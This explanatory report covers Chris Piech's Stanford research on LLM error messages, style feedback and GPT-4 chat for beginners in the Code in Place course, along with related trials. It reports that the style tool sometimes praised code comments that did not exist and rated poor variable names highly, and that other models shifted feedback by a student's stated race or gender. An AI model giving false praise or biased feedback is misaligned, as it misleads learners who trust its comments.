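# Chris Piech's research on AI feedback and tutoring for learners

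## Piech, Code in Place and the shortage of feedback

Chris Piech is an associate professor (teaching) of computer science at Stanford University who studies how people learn to program and builds software to help them. In 2020 he and his colleague Mehran Sahami created Code in Place, a free online course that teaches Python, a programming language, to beginners around the world. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Piech and his co-workers have tested large language models (LLMs) as a way to help these beginners. LLMs, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to write text or code in reply to a prompt. In the Stanford studies, LLMs explain error messages, comment on the style of a student's code, chat with students and draft feedback for teaching assistants. The results vary by task. Explanations of errors helped students fix them, but offering students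 a general chat window made them somewhat less likely to take the course's exam.

Piech began working on the subject well before LLMs were applied to it. His Stanford page lists a 2012 paper on modelling how students learn to program. The language app Duolingo uses one of his algorithms to track what a learner knows, according to Stanford Digital Education's *Foothill College and Stanford create online class on computer coding*.

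### How the course works

Code in Place opened in April 2020, early in the pandemic, as a public version of CS106A, Stanford's introductory programming course. Stanford AI Lab (2021) reported 10,428 students and 908 volunteer teachers in the first intake. Burks (2026), in *Creators of Code in Place champion human connection in two new courses*, reported a running total of nearly 100,000 students and 10,000 teachers.

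The guided course lasts six weeks. Stanford staff give the lectures, and volunteers lead weekly online sections of about ten students, according to Stanford Engineering's *Stanford’s Code in Place introductory programming course offers a new model*. The section leaders don't need to be experts. Many recently finished Code in Place or a similar course, and Piech considers this an advantage because they remember what it was like to be confused. He told Stanford Digital Education that so many people volunteer that the course has to turn some away.

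Students write their programs in a browser-based editor that comments on their work as they go, with short notes on small slips and longer remarks on misunderstandings or poor style. They receive no letter grades. *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024), which reports on the chat trial, describes an optional exam near the end of the course. Students who take it get comments on each problem but no score, and the certificate records only that they attempted it.

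Stanford Digital Education reports that about 65% of students complete the course, while Piech told Burks the figure was about 70%. Massive open online courses typically keep fewer than 10%. The comparison slightly favors Code in Place because applicants must work through a lesson and a programming exercise before the staff admit them, so those who start the course have already shown some persistence.

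### Why feedback is scarce

Feedback is scarce even though many people volunteer to teach. A section leader gives the course two or three hours a week, but a beginner can get stuck at any time, often on an error that an experienced programmer would see at once.

According to the Stanford AI Lab, a teaching team in an earlier study needed 24.9 hours to write feedback on 800 programs that students had assembled from ready-made blocks, a little under two minutes each. The 2021 Code in Place exam set five problems to 12,000 students, and the lab estimated that marking all 60,000 solutions by hand would take eight months of work. That is a few hours for each of that year's 1,120 volunteers, on top of their teaching, and an exam is a small part of the code that a beginner writes in six weeks. The year before, the staff had published the correct solutions and left students to compare their own.

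Teachers also can't write their comments once and reuse them. In 2014 Code.org, a large platform for teaching programming, recruited thousands of instructors to annotate student solutions, hoping to match each new solution to one that already had a comment. After thousands of hours of annotation, new students kept making new mistakes and trying new strategies, and Code.org dropped the scheme after two years. The lab found that even after a million solutions to one Code.org problem, there was a 15% chance that the next student would write something nobody had written before.

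### ProtoTransformer, and what LLMs changed

In 2021 Piech and colleagues tried ProtoTransformer, a neural network that could work with very few annotated solutions. They trained it on answers to eight CS106A exams that instructors had already marked against rubrics. Each rubric listed the misconceptions that a problem tends to bring out, such as inserting a piece of text in the wrong place. The designers treated each misconception as a separate recognition task and trained the network on many such tasks, with only a few marked examples for each, so that it became good at learning new ones.

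For a new problem, the network converts the few marked programs into lists of numbers, averages the lists for programs that share a mistake, and checks how close a new program's list is to that average. It works even on code that does not run, which the usual automatic tests cannot assess.

ProtoTransformer beat human teaching assistants by 6% on new questions from exams it had partly seen, but fell 8% short of them on entirely new exams. The team then used it on the 2021 Code in Place exam, mixing in some comments by human instructors without telling students which were which. Students agreed with 97.9% of the network's comments and 96.7% of the instructors'. These figures measure acceptance, and a beginner who has misunderstood a problem can't always tell whether a comment on it is correct. The trial also did not test whether students programmed better afterwards. Stanford AI Lab itself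 warned against concluding that AI could replace instructors, and against using the system for high-stakes grading.

ProtoTransformer still needed volunteers to mark a sample of answers to every new question, and staff to write a message for each misconception in advance. An LLM needs no marked student solutions. The course's software sends it the assignment, the student's code and an instruction, and the model writes a comment in ordinary sentences, even if the problem was not in its training data. But this gives staff less control over what students are told. ProtoTransformer could pick the wrong message, but only from messages that people had written. An LLM can produce a false explanation or give the answer away, and nobody checks its comments before the student reads them unless a teacher reviews them.

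### What a large, voluntary course can measure

Code in Place has enough students to test such tools by experiment. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups at random, give one group the tool and compare the groups later. Random assignment makes the groups roughly similar in talent, free time and other traits, including unrecorded ones, so the researchers can attribute a later difference to the tool, after allowing for chance.

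Few university courses have enough students for researchers to detect effects of the size that these AI tools seem to have. In the chat trial, Nie and colleagues gave 3,581 students access to GPT-4 and withheld it from 2,250. For the share of students who took the exam, the standard error (roughly, the size of difference that luck alone tends to produce) was 1.3 percentage points. In a lecture class of 300, split in the same proportion, it would be nearly 6 points, and an effect of four or five points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

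The difficulty is that students can leave Code in Place whenever they like. Of the 8,762 people who enrolled in 2023, a third did not complete the first week's assignments, and fewer than half of the remaining 5,831 took the exam. This freedom is useful for studying engagement because discouraged students can skip the exam, whereas they would take it anyway if it counted toward their grade.

The same freedom makes learning hard to measure, because students can skip the exam. If a tool puts weaker students off the exam, the average score rises even if nobody has learned anything. Counting absent students as zero makes the average too low, because nearly all of them would have scored something. Nie and colleagues therefore estimated the missing scores from what they knew about each student, which works only if students with similar records are equally likely to sit the exam. They also caution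 that the course centres on human teachers and probably attracts people who want to learn from them. The students in the trial were 31 on average, so the findings may not carry over to a school or a degree programme.

### The main studies

Most of the evidence comes from five studies. *A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1* (Wang, Mitchell and Piech, 2024) is a randomised controlled trial (RCT) that compared ways of explaining errors to students in a first programming course, usually called CS1. *AI Teaches the Art of Elegant Coding* (Woodrow, Malik and Piech, 2024) is about style feedback, meaning comments on whether code is readable and reusable as well as correct. The third study is the chat trial.

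Two later papers examine the quality of the feedback. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, trained a model on teachers' preferences between pieces of feedback. Koutcheme, Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *Aligning Small Language Models for Programming Feedback*, worked with an even smaller model. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and "8B" means eight billion parameters.

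| Study | Year | Model | Setting | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2024 | OpenAI's GPT | Code in Place | Repeated errors; attempts needed to fix an error |
| Woodrow and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-3.5-turbo | Code in Place | What students do with style feedback |
| Nie and colleagues | 2024 (trial in 2023) | GPT-4 | Code in Place | Exam participation, homework, attendance, exam scores |
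| Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o | Feedback drafts for teaching assistants | Which feedback teachers prefer |
| Koutcheme, Woodrow and Piech | 2026 | A 3B model against GPT-4.1 | Feedback on student programs | Rated quality of the feedback |

All of these models are older than the ones in use in December 2026, so findings about how often a model makes mistakes will be more out of date than findings about how students react to being offered one.

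### Piech's own view

Piech has worked on AI for education for most of his career, but he favors human tutors. According to the summary of his interview on The Future of Everything, a Stanford Engineering podcast, he thinks humans are great one-on-one, while AI is more consistent at grading and feedback. He values human tutors largely because they motivate students. He told Stanford Digital Education that, in a trial against AI tools, near-peer tutors "blow the AI out of the water", and that they inspire students and talk to them in ways that AI does not.

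Piech told Burks that ten minutes with a human teacher raised course completion by 10 percentage points, while access to a chatbot lowered it by 3. The figures come from two different trials, and the first describes time spent with a person, while the second describes only access to a tool. In the GPT-4 trial, only about one student in seven used the tool before the exam. The figures support Piech's case for offering students a person, but they are weaker evidence about what ten minutes with a good AI tutor would do.

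Piech told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, in 2020, "If you can have humans involved in the way education is delivered, you should." He added that in many situations this is not an option, and gave the community in Kenya where he grew up as an example.

Grading is the task Piech has been most willing to hand to AI. In 2024, his lab and Code.org launched an AI teaching assistant that assesses school students' code for their teachers, many of whom have no degree in the subject. The early evidence for it is thin. In *Code.org Launches AI Teaching Assistant For Grades 6-10 In Stanford Partnership*, theodp relays an EdWeek report that it halved one teacher's grading time in a pilot with twenty teachers.

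Piech was nervous about whether people would still want to learn to code once AI could do it for them. In Stanford Graduate School of Education's podcast episode *AI and the future of human learning* (2025), he recalled preparing for a smaller class and receiving 71,000 applications, twice as many as before. He said some of his Stanford students call this the most enjoyable time ever to program, because once they have learned the core principles they can produce ten times as much. He told Stanford Engineering that programming also teaches a way of thinking that helps people use AI and understand its ethics.

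Applications to a free course are a better guide to curiosity than to careers, but careers matter to these students. In the 2023 course, 46.8% gave a programming job as a reason for enrolling. In 2026, Piech's group announced Code in Place X, an accelerated version of the course explicitly built around a skill they think will last, explaining one's own work. Students may use AI on their assignments however they wish, but every week they have to answer a section leader's live questions about the work.

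## Trials of AI error messages and style feedback

When Python can't run a program, it prints an error message that makes sense mainly to people who already know the language. For instance, a beginner who tries to join a number to a piece of text sees "can only concatenate str", and has to know that "concatenate" means join and "str" means text. *It's Complicated* (2026), a paper on LLM feedback in a live programming course, reports that researchers were rewriting such messages for beginners well before LLMs, with mixed results.

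### The error-message trial

Wang and colleagues ran their trial on 8,762 Code in Place students from 146 countries. Some saw Python's standard error messages, and others saw versions based on methods from earlier research. The team added two types of its own: messages that drew on the course's discussion forum, and explanations that OpenAI's GPT wrote in real time. *Enhancing Programming Error Messages in Real Time with Generative AI* (Kimmel, Gipson and colleagues, 2024) identifies the model as GPT-4.

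GPT's explanations helped most. Students who got them were 23.1% less likely to repeat an error on their next attempt than students who got standard messages, and they needed 34.8% fewer additional attempts to fix it. Both figures are relative, so if students with standard messages repeated 40 of every 100 errors, students with GPT's explanations would repeat about 31.

The benefit did not differ significantly between students of different social and demographic backgrounds. Because the trial was large, this is fairly good evidence against a wide gap, though a small group could still have gained less than average without anyone detecting it.

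Wang and colleagues also looked at students' behaviour through the rest of the course, but both headline figures concern the student's current error, so a student who copies a correction from the message does as well on them as one who understands it.

### Why smaller trials found less

Santos and Becker (2024) got a much less encouraging result in *Not the Silver Bullet*. They gave 106 students six faulty C programs to fix. For each program, they randomly assigned each student an error message from GCC (a standard compiler, which translates C into instructions a computer can run), an explanation by GPT-4, or an explanation written by an expert. Students fixed the program faster with GPT-4's explanation than with GCC's message in only one of the six tasks. In most tasks, they did better with the expert's explanation than with GPT-4's.

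Both results may be right, because Santos and Becker timed the repair, while Wang and colleagues counted attempts. A paragraph-long message takes longer to read than a one-line message, so a student can make two fewer failed attempts and still finish no sooner. Students in Code in Place were also fixing code they had just written, while Santos and Becker's students first had to understand somebody else's program, which takes time regardless of the message. With about 35 students per message in each task, only a large difference would have been distinguishable from chance.

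Santos and Becker also made GCC's messages easier to use than they normally are by showing students only the first one. A single mistake in C often produces a series of misleading messages. The handwritten explanations set a high standard for comparison, since their author worked from the actual fault in the program and finished before seeing any of GPT-4's output. They show that GPT-4's explanations could be improved, but no course can have an expert explain every error.

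Results from other studies are similarly mixed. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), 103 people tried to fix Python errors using standard or LLM-written messages. They found the LLM's plainer, action-oriented messages clearer and less demanding, but those messages did not significantly improve how many errors they fixed or how fast. Students' opinions of a message are therefore a poor guide to whether it helps. By contrast, *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Pankiewicz and Baker in which 248 students got compiler messages with or without GPT-4o's comments. Those who got the comments resolved errors faster and reported less confusion.

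How much of the solution the model reveals seems to matter too. Kimmel and colleagues told GPT-4 to give a hint without code or direct instructions. Their 42 students submitted an average of 6.4 programs for one assignment, more than any class in the previous ten years. Eight of the nine students who answered a follow-up survey mentioned vagueness. One said the AI's hint was to check the loop, but the program had two loops. Some students may have resubmitted just to get another hint. Earlier classes are also a weaker comparison than a random control group.

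Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, asked a small OpenAI model for a brief hint about one important problem in the student's code, again with no suggested changes. Among 215 students, the odds of eventually solving a problem were 2.33 times as high with these hints as with no AI help. When the model instead supplied an example input meant to make the program fail, it did not reliably help students, and about a third of the examples were defective.

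The hints did not significantly raise the chance that the next submission would be better, an outcome close to the one Wang and colleagues measured. Heickal and Lan also call their results associations, because students received feedback only after a wrong answer. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) reports that, in another online course, LLM comments with less guidance were associated with slightly faster solutions than those with more. So there is a reasonable case for short, specific explanations, but little evidence yet on whether students make fewer errors later, when they work without them.

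### How the style tool works

Woodrow and colleagues built their tool to comment on style only after a program has passed all its tests, so students don't have to worry about variable names while their code is still broken. Comments arrive about five seconds after a student asks for them. The student then can't ask again about the same problem for ten minutes, because the designers wanted students to think about the advice first.

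The tool covers four aspects of style. It uses an LLM, GPT-3.5-turbo, for two of them, the names of variables and functions and the comments (notes in the code that the computer ignores). Fixed rules check the rest by static analysis, which means inspecting code without running it. They flag "magic numbers" (bare values that ought to have a name), functions of more than 15 lines, and passages of more than four lines that appear in two functions. Judging a name, unlike counting lines, requires some idea of what the program is for.

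When the designers sent GPT-3.5 only the code, it overlooked some names and got line numbers wrong. They therefore had their software send two lists with the code, one of every variable and the values assigned to it, and one of every existing comment and its line number. They also had the model reply in JSON, a format that puts each piece of information under a fixed label, so the software can check the reply and display only the parts meant for students.

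For every variable, GPT-3.5 has to score the name and state whether it misleads the reader about the kind of value it holds. These steps are there only to improve the model's judgement. Students never see the scores, but asking for them made the model much better at telling good names from bad. Without the question about misleading names, the model did not recognise such names at all.

Woodrow and colleagues illustrate this with a short program that asks for a weight on Earth and prints the equivalent on Mars. The student converts the typed text to a number called `weight_str`, multiplies it by 0.378 to get `z`, and converts `z` back to text as `s`. The program works, but `weight_str` is a bad name because "str" stands for text and the variable holds a number. The model's feedback pointed this out and also suggested more descriptive names for `z` and `s`. It praised the student's one comment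 and proposed two more, to explain the conversion and where 0.378 comes from.

The tool ran for five weeks and made just under 56,000 requests to the model for $90, or about a sixth of a cent per request. The paper puts the cost at less than half a cent per student who used the tool, which is too low. Spread over all 8,310 students in the trial, $90 comes to about a cent each. Most of them never used the tool, so the cost per user was higher than that, though still low enough for any course to afford.

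### Timing or nudging?

The trial tested whether students engage more with style feedback when it comes immediately. One group got the previous week's comments each Monday. The other two groups could get comments as soon as their program worked, but only one of them was nudged by an on-screen invitation to look at them.

| Group | Students | Share who used the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Comments the following Monday | 850 | 7.27% |
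| Comments at once, no nudge | 3,265 | 6.56% |
| Comments at once, with a nudge | 4,195 | 44.69% |

Woodrow and colleagues report that students with real-time feedback were five times more likely to view it than students with delayed feedback, and conclude that timeliness is crucial, but the rates in the table suggest that the nudge made the difference. Without the nudge, students who could get comments immediately used them slightly less than students who had to wait, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Use rose by 38 percentage points with the nudge.

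The factor of five does not match the table either. The nudged group's rate is 6.1 times the delayed group's, and the combined rate of the two immediate groups is 3.9 times the delayed group's. Woodrow and colleagues also report that 11% of men and 10.4% of women used the tool, but the group rates imply that about 26% of all students did, so they may have counted use in more than one way.

Getting comments immediately might still matter when students are prompted to read them. Testing this would have required a group that got delayed comments with a nudge, such as a message on Monday morning. The trial does show that students rarely look for style advice on their own and that many will read it when invited.

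The group sizes also differed from the plan, which was to put 45% of students in each immediate group. The nudged group ended up with about 50% and the other with 39%, too big a gap for chance to explain, and the paper gives no reason for it. The gap can't account for the main result, though, because even if all of the roughly 475 students missing from the group without a nudge had used the tool, that group's rate would have been only about 18%.

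### Did the advice improve students' code?

The evidence here is weaker because students chose whether to view the feedback. Woodrow and colleagues compared viewers with non-viewers in the nudged group, using a sample of code from three assignments. Instructors scored the code by hand without knowing who had viewed the feedback. Viewers scored slightly higher on the first assignment, which came before the tool's release, and the gap was larger on the next two.

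The widening gap is encouraging because a fixed difference in tidiness between the two groups would not explain it. But students who accept an offer of advice probably also put more work into the course, so their code might have improved faster anyway.

The paper's figure of 79% comes from an even narrower group. Among students who viewed the tool's advice, then went back to a working program and changed its style, 79% used the advice. That is not the share of all students who read the comments and acted on them. Among students who edited working code, viewers were much more likely than non-viewers to change its style, but people who open style comments are often already thinking about style.

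The trial's design allowed a fairer test. Because the trial assigned the nudge at random, instructors could have scored code from everyone in the nudged group and everyone in the group without a nudge, so that the comparison did not depend on who chose to view the comments. Woodrow and colleagues set the other groups aside because so few of their students used the tool, but low use makes for a good control group. Including students who never viewed the comments would dilute the difference. If viewing them raised a student's score by one point, the nudged group would gain about 0.38 points on average, and detecting that might take a lot of hand grading.

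### False praise and bad names

Woodrow and colleagues say the feedback on the Mars program is typical of the tool's output. They also describe several kinds of failure but don't say how common each was. The model sometimes praised students' code comments when the program had none. It sometimes gave poor names high scores, so a student might conclude that `z` was a good name for a weight on Mars. Its suggested names were inconsistent, and some were far too long or no better than the student's own.

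About 30% of the students in the real-time group rated the feedback, and 97% of those who did called it helpful. But as with ProtoTransformer, beginners' approval is weak evidence that the comments were correct.

The false praise looks preventable, because the software had already listed the program's comments and could have blocked the praise whenever the list was empty. But no simple rule will catch a bad judgement about a name. *CodeStylist* (2026) presents a newer tool that checks code against a course's own style standard. Teaching staff who reviewed the tool thought it promising as an aid to revision, and the paper recommends presenting such feedback as something for students to inspect rather than as a verdict.

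### Keeping student details out

The Stanford team sent the model the student's code and nothing about the student. They checked thousands of replies and found nothing inappropriate or demographically biased. They also used a program that classifies text as positive or negative, and found no difference between the comments that men and women received.

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), a study of writing feedback, shows why the precaution was sensible. The researchers gave 600 eighth-grade essays to four models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, and asked each to comment as an English teacher would. They then repeated the request with one sentence added about the writer, for example that the student was Black, was female or lacked motivation. The same essays then received different feedback. When told the writer was an English language learner, the models wrote more about spelling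 and grammar and less about argument and evidence. They gave more praise and less criticism when told the writer was Black, and expressed more affection when told the writer was female.

To measure the shift, Tan and colleagues counted how often the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each label appeared. For English language learners, these words made up 4.9% of the feedback when the models had no information about the student, and 3.8 percentage points more when the label was present. For Black students, the share nearly tripled from about 1%. The study did not test whether students learned less from the altered feedback, though feedback only about spelling gives a student little help in improving an argument.

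Leaving out the label removes most, but perhaps not all, of this effect. Names alone, such as Lakisha or Juan, produced smaller and less consistent shifts, and earlier research found that LLMs can infer things about a writer from the writing. Code gives fewer clues than an essay, but Code in Place students come from many countries, and some may well write comments or variable names in another language. The Stanford team's test for positive or negative wording would also miss some of what Tan and colleagues found, because feedback can shift its focus from argument to grammar without becoming less friendly.

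Tan told The Hechinger Report that teachers should review AI feedback before passing it on. That would also catch praise for comments that don't exist, but students would no longer get feedback in five seconds.

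## The trial of GPT-4 chat

In 2023, Nie and colleagues tested a chat window where students could ask GPT-4 about anything in the course. Its scope was broader than that of error messages and style comments, which each serve one narrow purpose, but students had to think of a question first.

### How the trial worked

The trial covered everyone who had finished the first week's assignments. At the start of week 4, the team emailed about 60% of them, chosen at random, and added a button for the chat to their home page. The others got neither. The team waited until week 4 because some earlier research suggested that too many hints too early can hurt learning. The exam opened nine days later.

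The chat looked much like ChatGPT. Before using it, students saw a page of advice. The page promised instant support but warned that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong, that depending on it could make programming harder to learn, and that its replies could be unsettling. It also told students not to ask for solutions to the weekly tasks and warned them that staff could see their conversations. The team put the assignments into GPT-4's instructions so that it wouldn't readily solve them, but did not spend much time testing whether students could get around this.

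Few students took up the offer. Although 77.6% opened the email, only 15.1% clicked the link, and 510 students (14.2%) used GPT-4 before the exam. Nie and colleagues call these students adopters and consider 14% typical for an optional tool in this course. But the success of the style tool's on-screen invitation suggests that a similar invitation next to the student's code might have produced many more adopters.

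Students without chat still had some AI help. *A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1* reports exactly the same enrolment, so the error-message trial evidently ran in the same 2023 course. Nie and colleagues also describe the style tool as a second optional tool in the course. The chat trial therefore measures what a general chat window added to a course where GPT was already explaining some students' errors and commenting on some students' code.

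### Fewer students took the exam

| Group | Students | Took the exam | Average score of those who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered GPT-4 | 3,581 | 44.1% | 87.0 |
| Not offered GPT-4 | 2,250 | 48.4% | 86.1 |
| Offered it and used it (adopters) | 510 | 62.4% | 88.4 |
| Offered it and did not use it | 3,071 | 41.1% | 86.6 |

The difference between the first two rows is the effect of offering students the tool, whether or not they used it. Exam participation fell by 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.9). Because the team ran 15 tests, one of them could easily have looked significant by chance. The result was still significant (p = 0.02) after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. One passage of the paper swaps the two groups' participation rates, but the counts show that 44.1% of the students offered GPT-4 took the exam (1,579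 of 3,581).

Homework completion rates were also similar in the two groups before the offer and then diverged. By week 6, the rates were 45.2% for students who received the offer and 49.8% for those who did not. Section attendance that week was lower in the group with the offer, at 58.8% against 61.6%, but this difference was not statistically significant after the correction.

Nie and colleagues were surprised, because novelty usually raises engagement in education experiments. Engagement had gone up in other Code in Place experiments that advertised new features in the same way, so it is unlikely that students were simply tired of emails.

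Adopters took the exam much more often than anyone else, but keen students are more likely to try a new tool, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 encouraged them. The email and the button probably put off many students who never used the chat. If the offer had discouraged only the 14.2% who did use it, their participation would have had to fall by about 30 points, from roughly 93% to 62%, to account for the whole drop. Nothing in their earlier record suggests that 93% of them would have taken an optional exam. They had attended an average of 1.75 of the first two sections, compared with 1.64 for the students who ignored the offer.

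The effect seemed to reverse in the poorest countries. Nie and colleagues grouped countries by the United Nations Human Development Index, which combines health, schooling and living standards. Among students from countries in the lowest category, 42.3% of those offered GPT-4 took the exam, compared with 27.5% of those not offered it. But this comparison involved only 180 students, and the difference was far from significant after correction (p = 0.68). Use of the chat can't easily explain the difference either. It amounts to about 16 extra students taking the exam, and only 16 students in the group used GPT-4, so all of them would have to be students who would otherwise have skipped the exam.

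### Explanations for the fall

Nie and colleagues offer four explanations, though the trial was not designed to test any of them. One is that the offer reminded students that AI might take the programming jobs they hoped for. Participation fell by about six points among students aged 23 to 40, compared with one point among those aged 18 to 22. It also fell by 7.5 points among students with a moderate amount of programming experience, a result that remained statistically significant after the correction. The older students and those with moderate experience are plausibly the closest to applying for jobs.

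The more direct evidence is weak. Among students offered GPT-4, 43.4% of those who had given a programming job as a reason for enrolling took the exam, compared with 44.7% of those who had not. A gap that small could have existed without the offer. The fall in exam participation among job seekers should be compared with the fall among everyone else, which also requires the control group's rates.

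Mistrust of AI may also help explain the fall in participation. Students told the team they worried about privacy, AI's reliability and its place in society. In an Ipsos survey of 31 countries at about the same time, 52% of adults said AI made them nervous, and trust was generally higher in emerging markets than in rich countries. The trial shows a similar pattern. Participation fell by 5.9 points in the most developed countries, 5.1 in the next group and 1.8 in the one after that, and appeared to rise in the poorest. The team adds that people who choose a course built around human teachers may find a chatbot intrusive. However, students who saw a version of the advice page that stressed the benefits were no more engaged later than those who saw one that stressed the risks. Only students who had already clicked through would have read either version, so this is weak evidence about the rest.

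The third explanation is a threat to students' identity. A beginner who finds programming hard and then sees a machine do it easily may stop thinking of herself as a future programmer. Earlier research links identity to motivation, but the trial provides no direct evidence for this explanation.

Finally, some students may have left because they preferred ChatGPT after trying the course's chat. ChatGPT had no rules against solving the homework, and they could have kept learning there without the researchers seeing it. This is the most optimistic explanation, but it fits the trial poorly because so few students tried the course's chat. Only 2% of those who answered a survey said they had used ChatGPT during the course, although students who had left were probably less likely to answer.

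If much of the fall came from students who never opened the chat, the explanations based on job worries and mistrust look stronger, since an email alone is enough to cause either. A trial could test this by sending some students an email about AI without giving them a tool.

### Did GPT-4 help the students who used it?

Students who were offered GPT-4 chose whether to use it, so comparing adopters' scores with everyone else's would be biased. Nie and colleagues corrected for this with a standard method from economics. Because the offer was random, the control group should contain about the same share of would-be adopters as the group offered GPT-4. The method works even though these students can't be identified.

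It does need one large assumption, that the offer changed a student's score only if the student used the chat. The students who ignored it would then have scored the same without it, and the whole difference between the two groups must come from the adopters:

effect of the offer = share of adopters × effect on adopters

Among students who took the exam, those offered GPT-4 scored 0.91 points higher out of 100. Adopters made up about 20% of the exam takers in that group, compared with 14.2% of the whole group, because they were more likely to take the exam. Dividing the 0.91-point effect of the offer by the 0.20 share of adopters gives an estimated effect on adopters of about 4.5 points.

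The paper's preferred estimate is higher, at 6.86 points. It covers all 5,831 students, with predicted scores for the 3,163 who skipped the exam. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 14.13, and the result is not significant after correction. A 95% interval, which the paper uses for participation, would probably include zero.

The 6.86 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. With predicted scores included, the effect of the offer is 0.67 points, and dividing that by 0.142, the share of adopters, gives about 4.7. The interval for the 0.67 runs from −0.37 to 1.72, and it should still include zero after the division. The team calculated the effect on adopters separately in two halves of the data and averaged the results, which may account for some of the gap, but the paper does not explain it.

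#### Missing scores

More than half of the scores are predictions, and the predictions are poor. When the team tested their best model on students who had taken the exam, its typical error was about 19 points. Those students' scores had a standard deviation of 19 to 20 points, so the model did little better than predicting the average for every student. It can't do much to correct for differences between the students who took the exam and those who didn't.

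Leaving out the absent students can also bias the comparison. The offer of GPT-4 kept away about one in eleven of the students who would otherwise have taken the exam. If these students would have scored ten points lower than the rest, their absence would raise the group's average by about 0.9 points, which is the entire effect of the offer among exam takers. Ten points is a small gap on this exam, where half the exam takers scored 96 or more and others scored far lower. Counting absent students as zero reverses the result, with averages of 38.4 for students offered GPT-4 and 41.7 for the others, but this difference mostly reflects attendance.

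#### Effects on students who never used it

Nie and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the offer affected scores only through students' use of GPT-4, but acknowledge that this can't be verified. The engagement results make the assumption doubtful, because homework completion began to fall behind once the offer went out, and students who practise less may do worse on the exam. That would hide some of GPT-4's benefit, but if weaker students skipped the exam, the results would exaggerate it.

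Students who ignored the offer averaged 86.6, about half a point more than the control group, which is a further reason for doubt. The team treats this difference as negligible, and it could easily be chance, but it makes up nearly half of the 0.91 points on which the estimate is based. If the offer had no effect on these students, then the control-group students who would have accepted it must have averaged about 84, pulling down their group's average.

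The 4.5-point estimate implies that, without GPT-4, adopters would have done worse than their classmates. Yet adopters had attended more sections and had scored about the same as other students on the application's programming exercise. The estimate might still be right, but it is too uncertain to guide a decision about whether to offer chat.

### What students asked

Nie and colleagues attribute the higher scores to how adopters used the chat, and the conversations look constructive. In the largest share, between 38% and 53% depending on the group, students asked GPT-4 to clarify a concept. Another 14% to 21% were about Python or the course's tools. Students tried to trick GPT-4 into giving them homework answers in only 1% to 4% of conversations, and the team found nobody pasting in exam questions. The course gives no grades, so students had little reason to cheat, and they knew that staff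 could read what they typed.

The team also varied the suggested questions students saw when they opened the chat. One group saw questions about coding, another about learning resources and a third about emotional support, while a fourth saw none. Conversations about concepts were most common among students with coding suggestions (53.3%) and least common among those with suggestions about resources (37.6%). The suggestions had no detectable effect on how students did in the course, though nine days is a short time for an effect to appear.

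### Testing the design of the chatbot

The 2023 trial tested a single design, a separate page that students reached through an email or a button, so it can't show whether the chat itself or its presentation caused the trouble. In *Chatbot Extravaganza!*, a poster supervised by Piech and John Mitchell, Wang (2024) proposed comparing several designs in Code in Place. The chat would appear beside the lessons. One group would get a basic chatbot that withheld solutions, and another a chatbot that drew on course materials and the student's context. A third would share a public chat in which the AI answered only when tagged, and a fourth would have no chatbot. Besides correctness and engagement, Wang planned to measure curiosity, for instance by whether students started their own projects.

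Piech lists a 2025 paper with Wang, Thomas Jefferson and Mitchell on the effects of a chatbot's placement, personification (how far it is made to seem like a person) and functionality in a global introductory course. Placement is directly relevant to the low take-up in 2023, and personification is relevant to the idea that students in a human-centred course find AI intrusive.

### Trials where students could not skip the test

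Other researchers have avoided missing scores by running their trials in supervised sessions. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested two GPT-4 tutors on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised with or without one of the tutors, then took an exam without help. One tutor, GPT Base, worked much like ChatGPT. The other, GPT Tutor, had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

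Both tutors raised practice scores, GPT Base by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while GPT Tutor made no significant difference. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used it as a crutch, and that its mistakes were not the main problem. Unlike in Code in Place, practice counted towards students' grades, which gave them a reason to want answers.

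Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got a better result with ordinary ChatGPT. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later. About 68% of them used AI. Dividing the immediate gain by that share, the method Nie and colleagues used, would put the effect on users at about 10 points. It would also make any error in the original difference about 1.5 times as large, compared with seven times in the Code in Place trial, where the difference was divided by 14.2%.

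Contractor and Reyes also found that the test gains lasted among students who mainly asked AI to explain things. Students who had AI write for them produced better essays at first, but the improvement disappeared when they had to write without it. The students chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners. Still, the pattern fits the Turkish result and suggests that the adopters in Code in Place, who mostly asked about concepts, were using GPT-4 in a way that could have helped them.

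None of this answers the engagement question, because students in a supervised session can't simply stop taking part. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer because it followed students over a semester. All of them had the same chatbot, which withheld answers until they had made an effort. For some, the software also used their conversations and code to choose the difficulty of each new problem. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*, these students scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. The study attributes the gain to sustained engagement. Unlike the chat button in Code in Place, the personalised sequence reached every student assigned to it, including those who would never have thought of a question to ask.

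## Training a model on teachers' preferences

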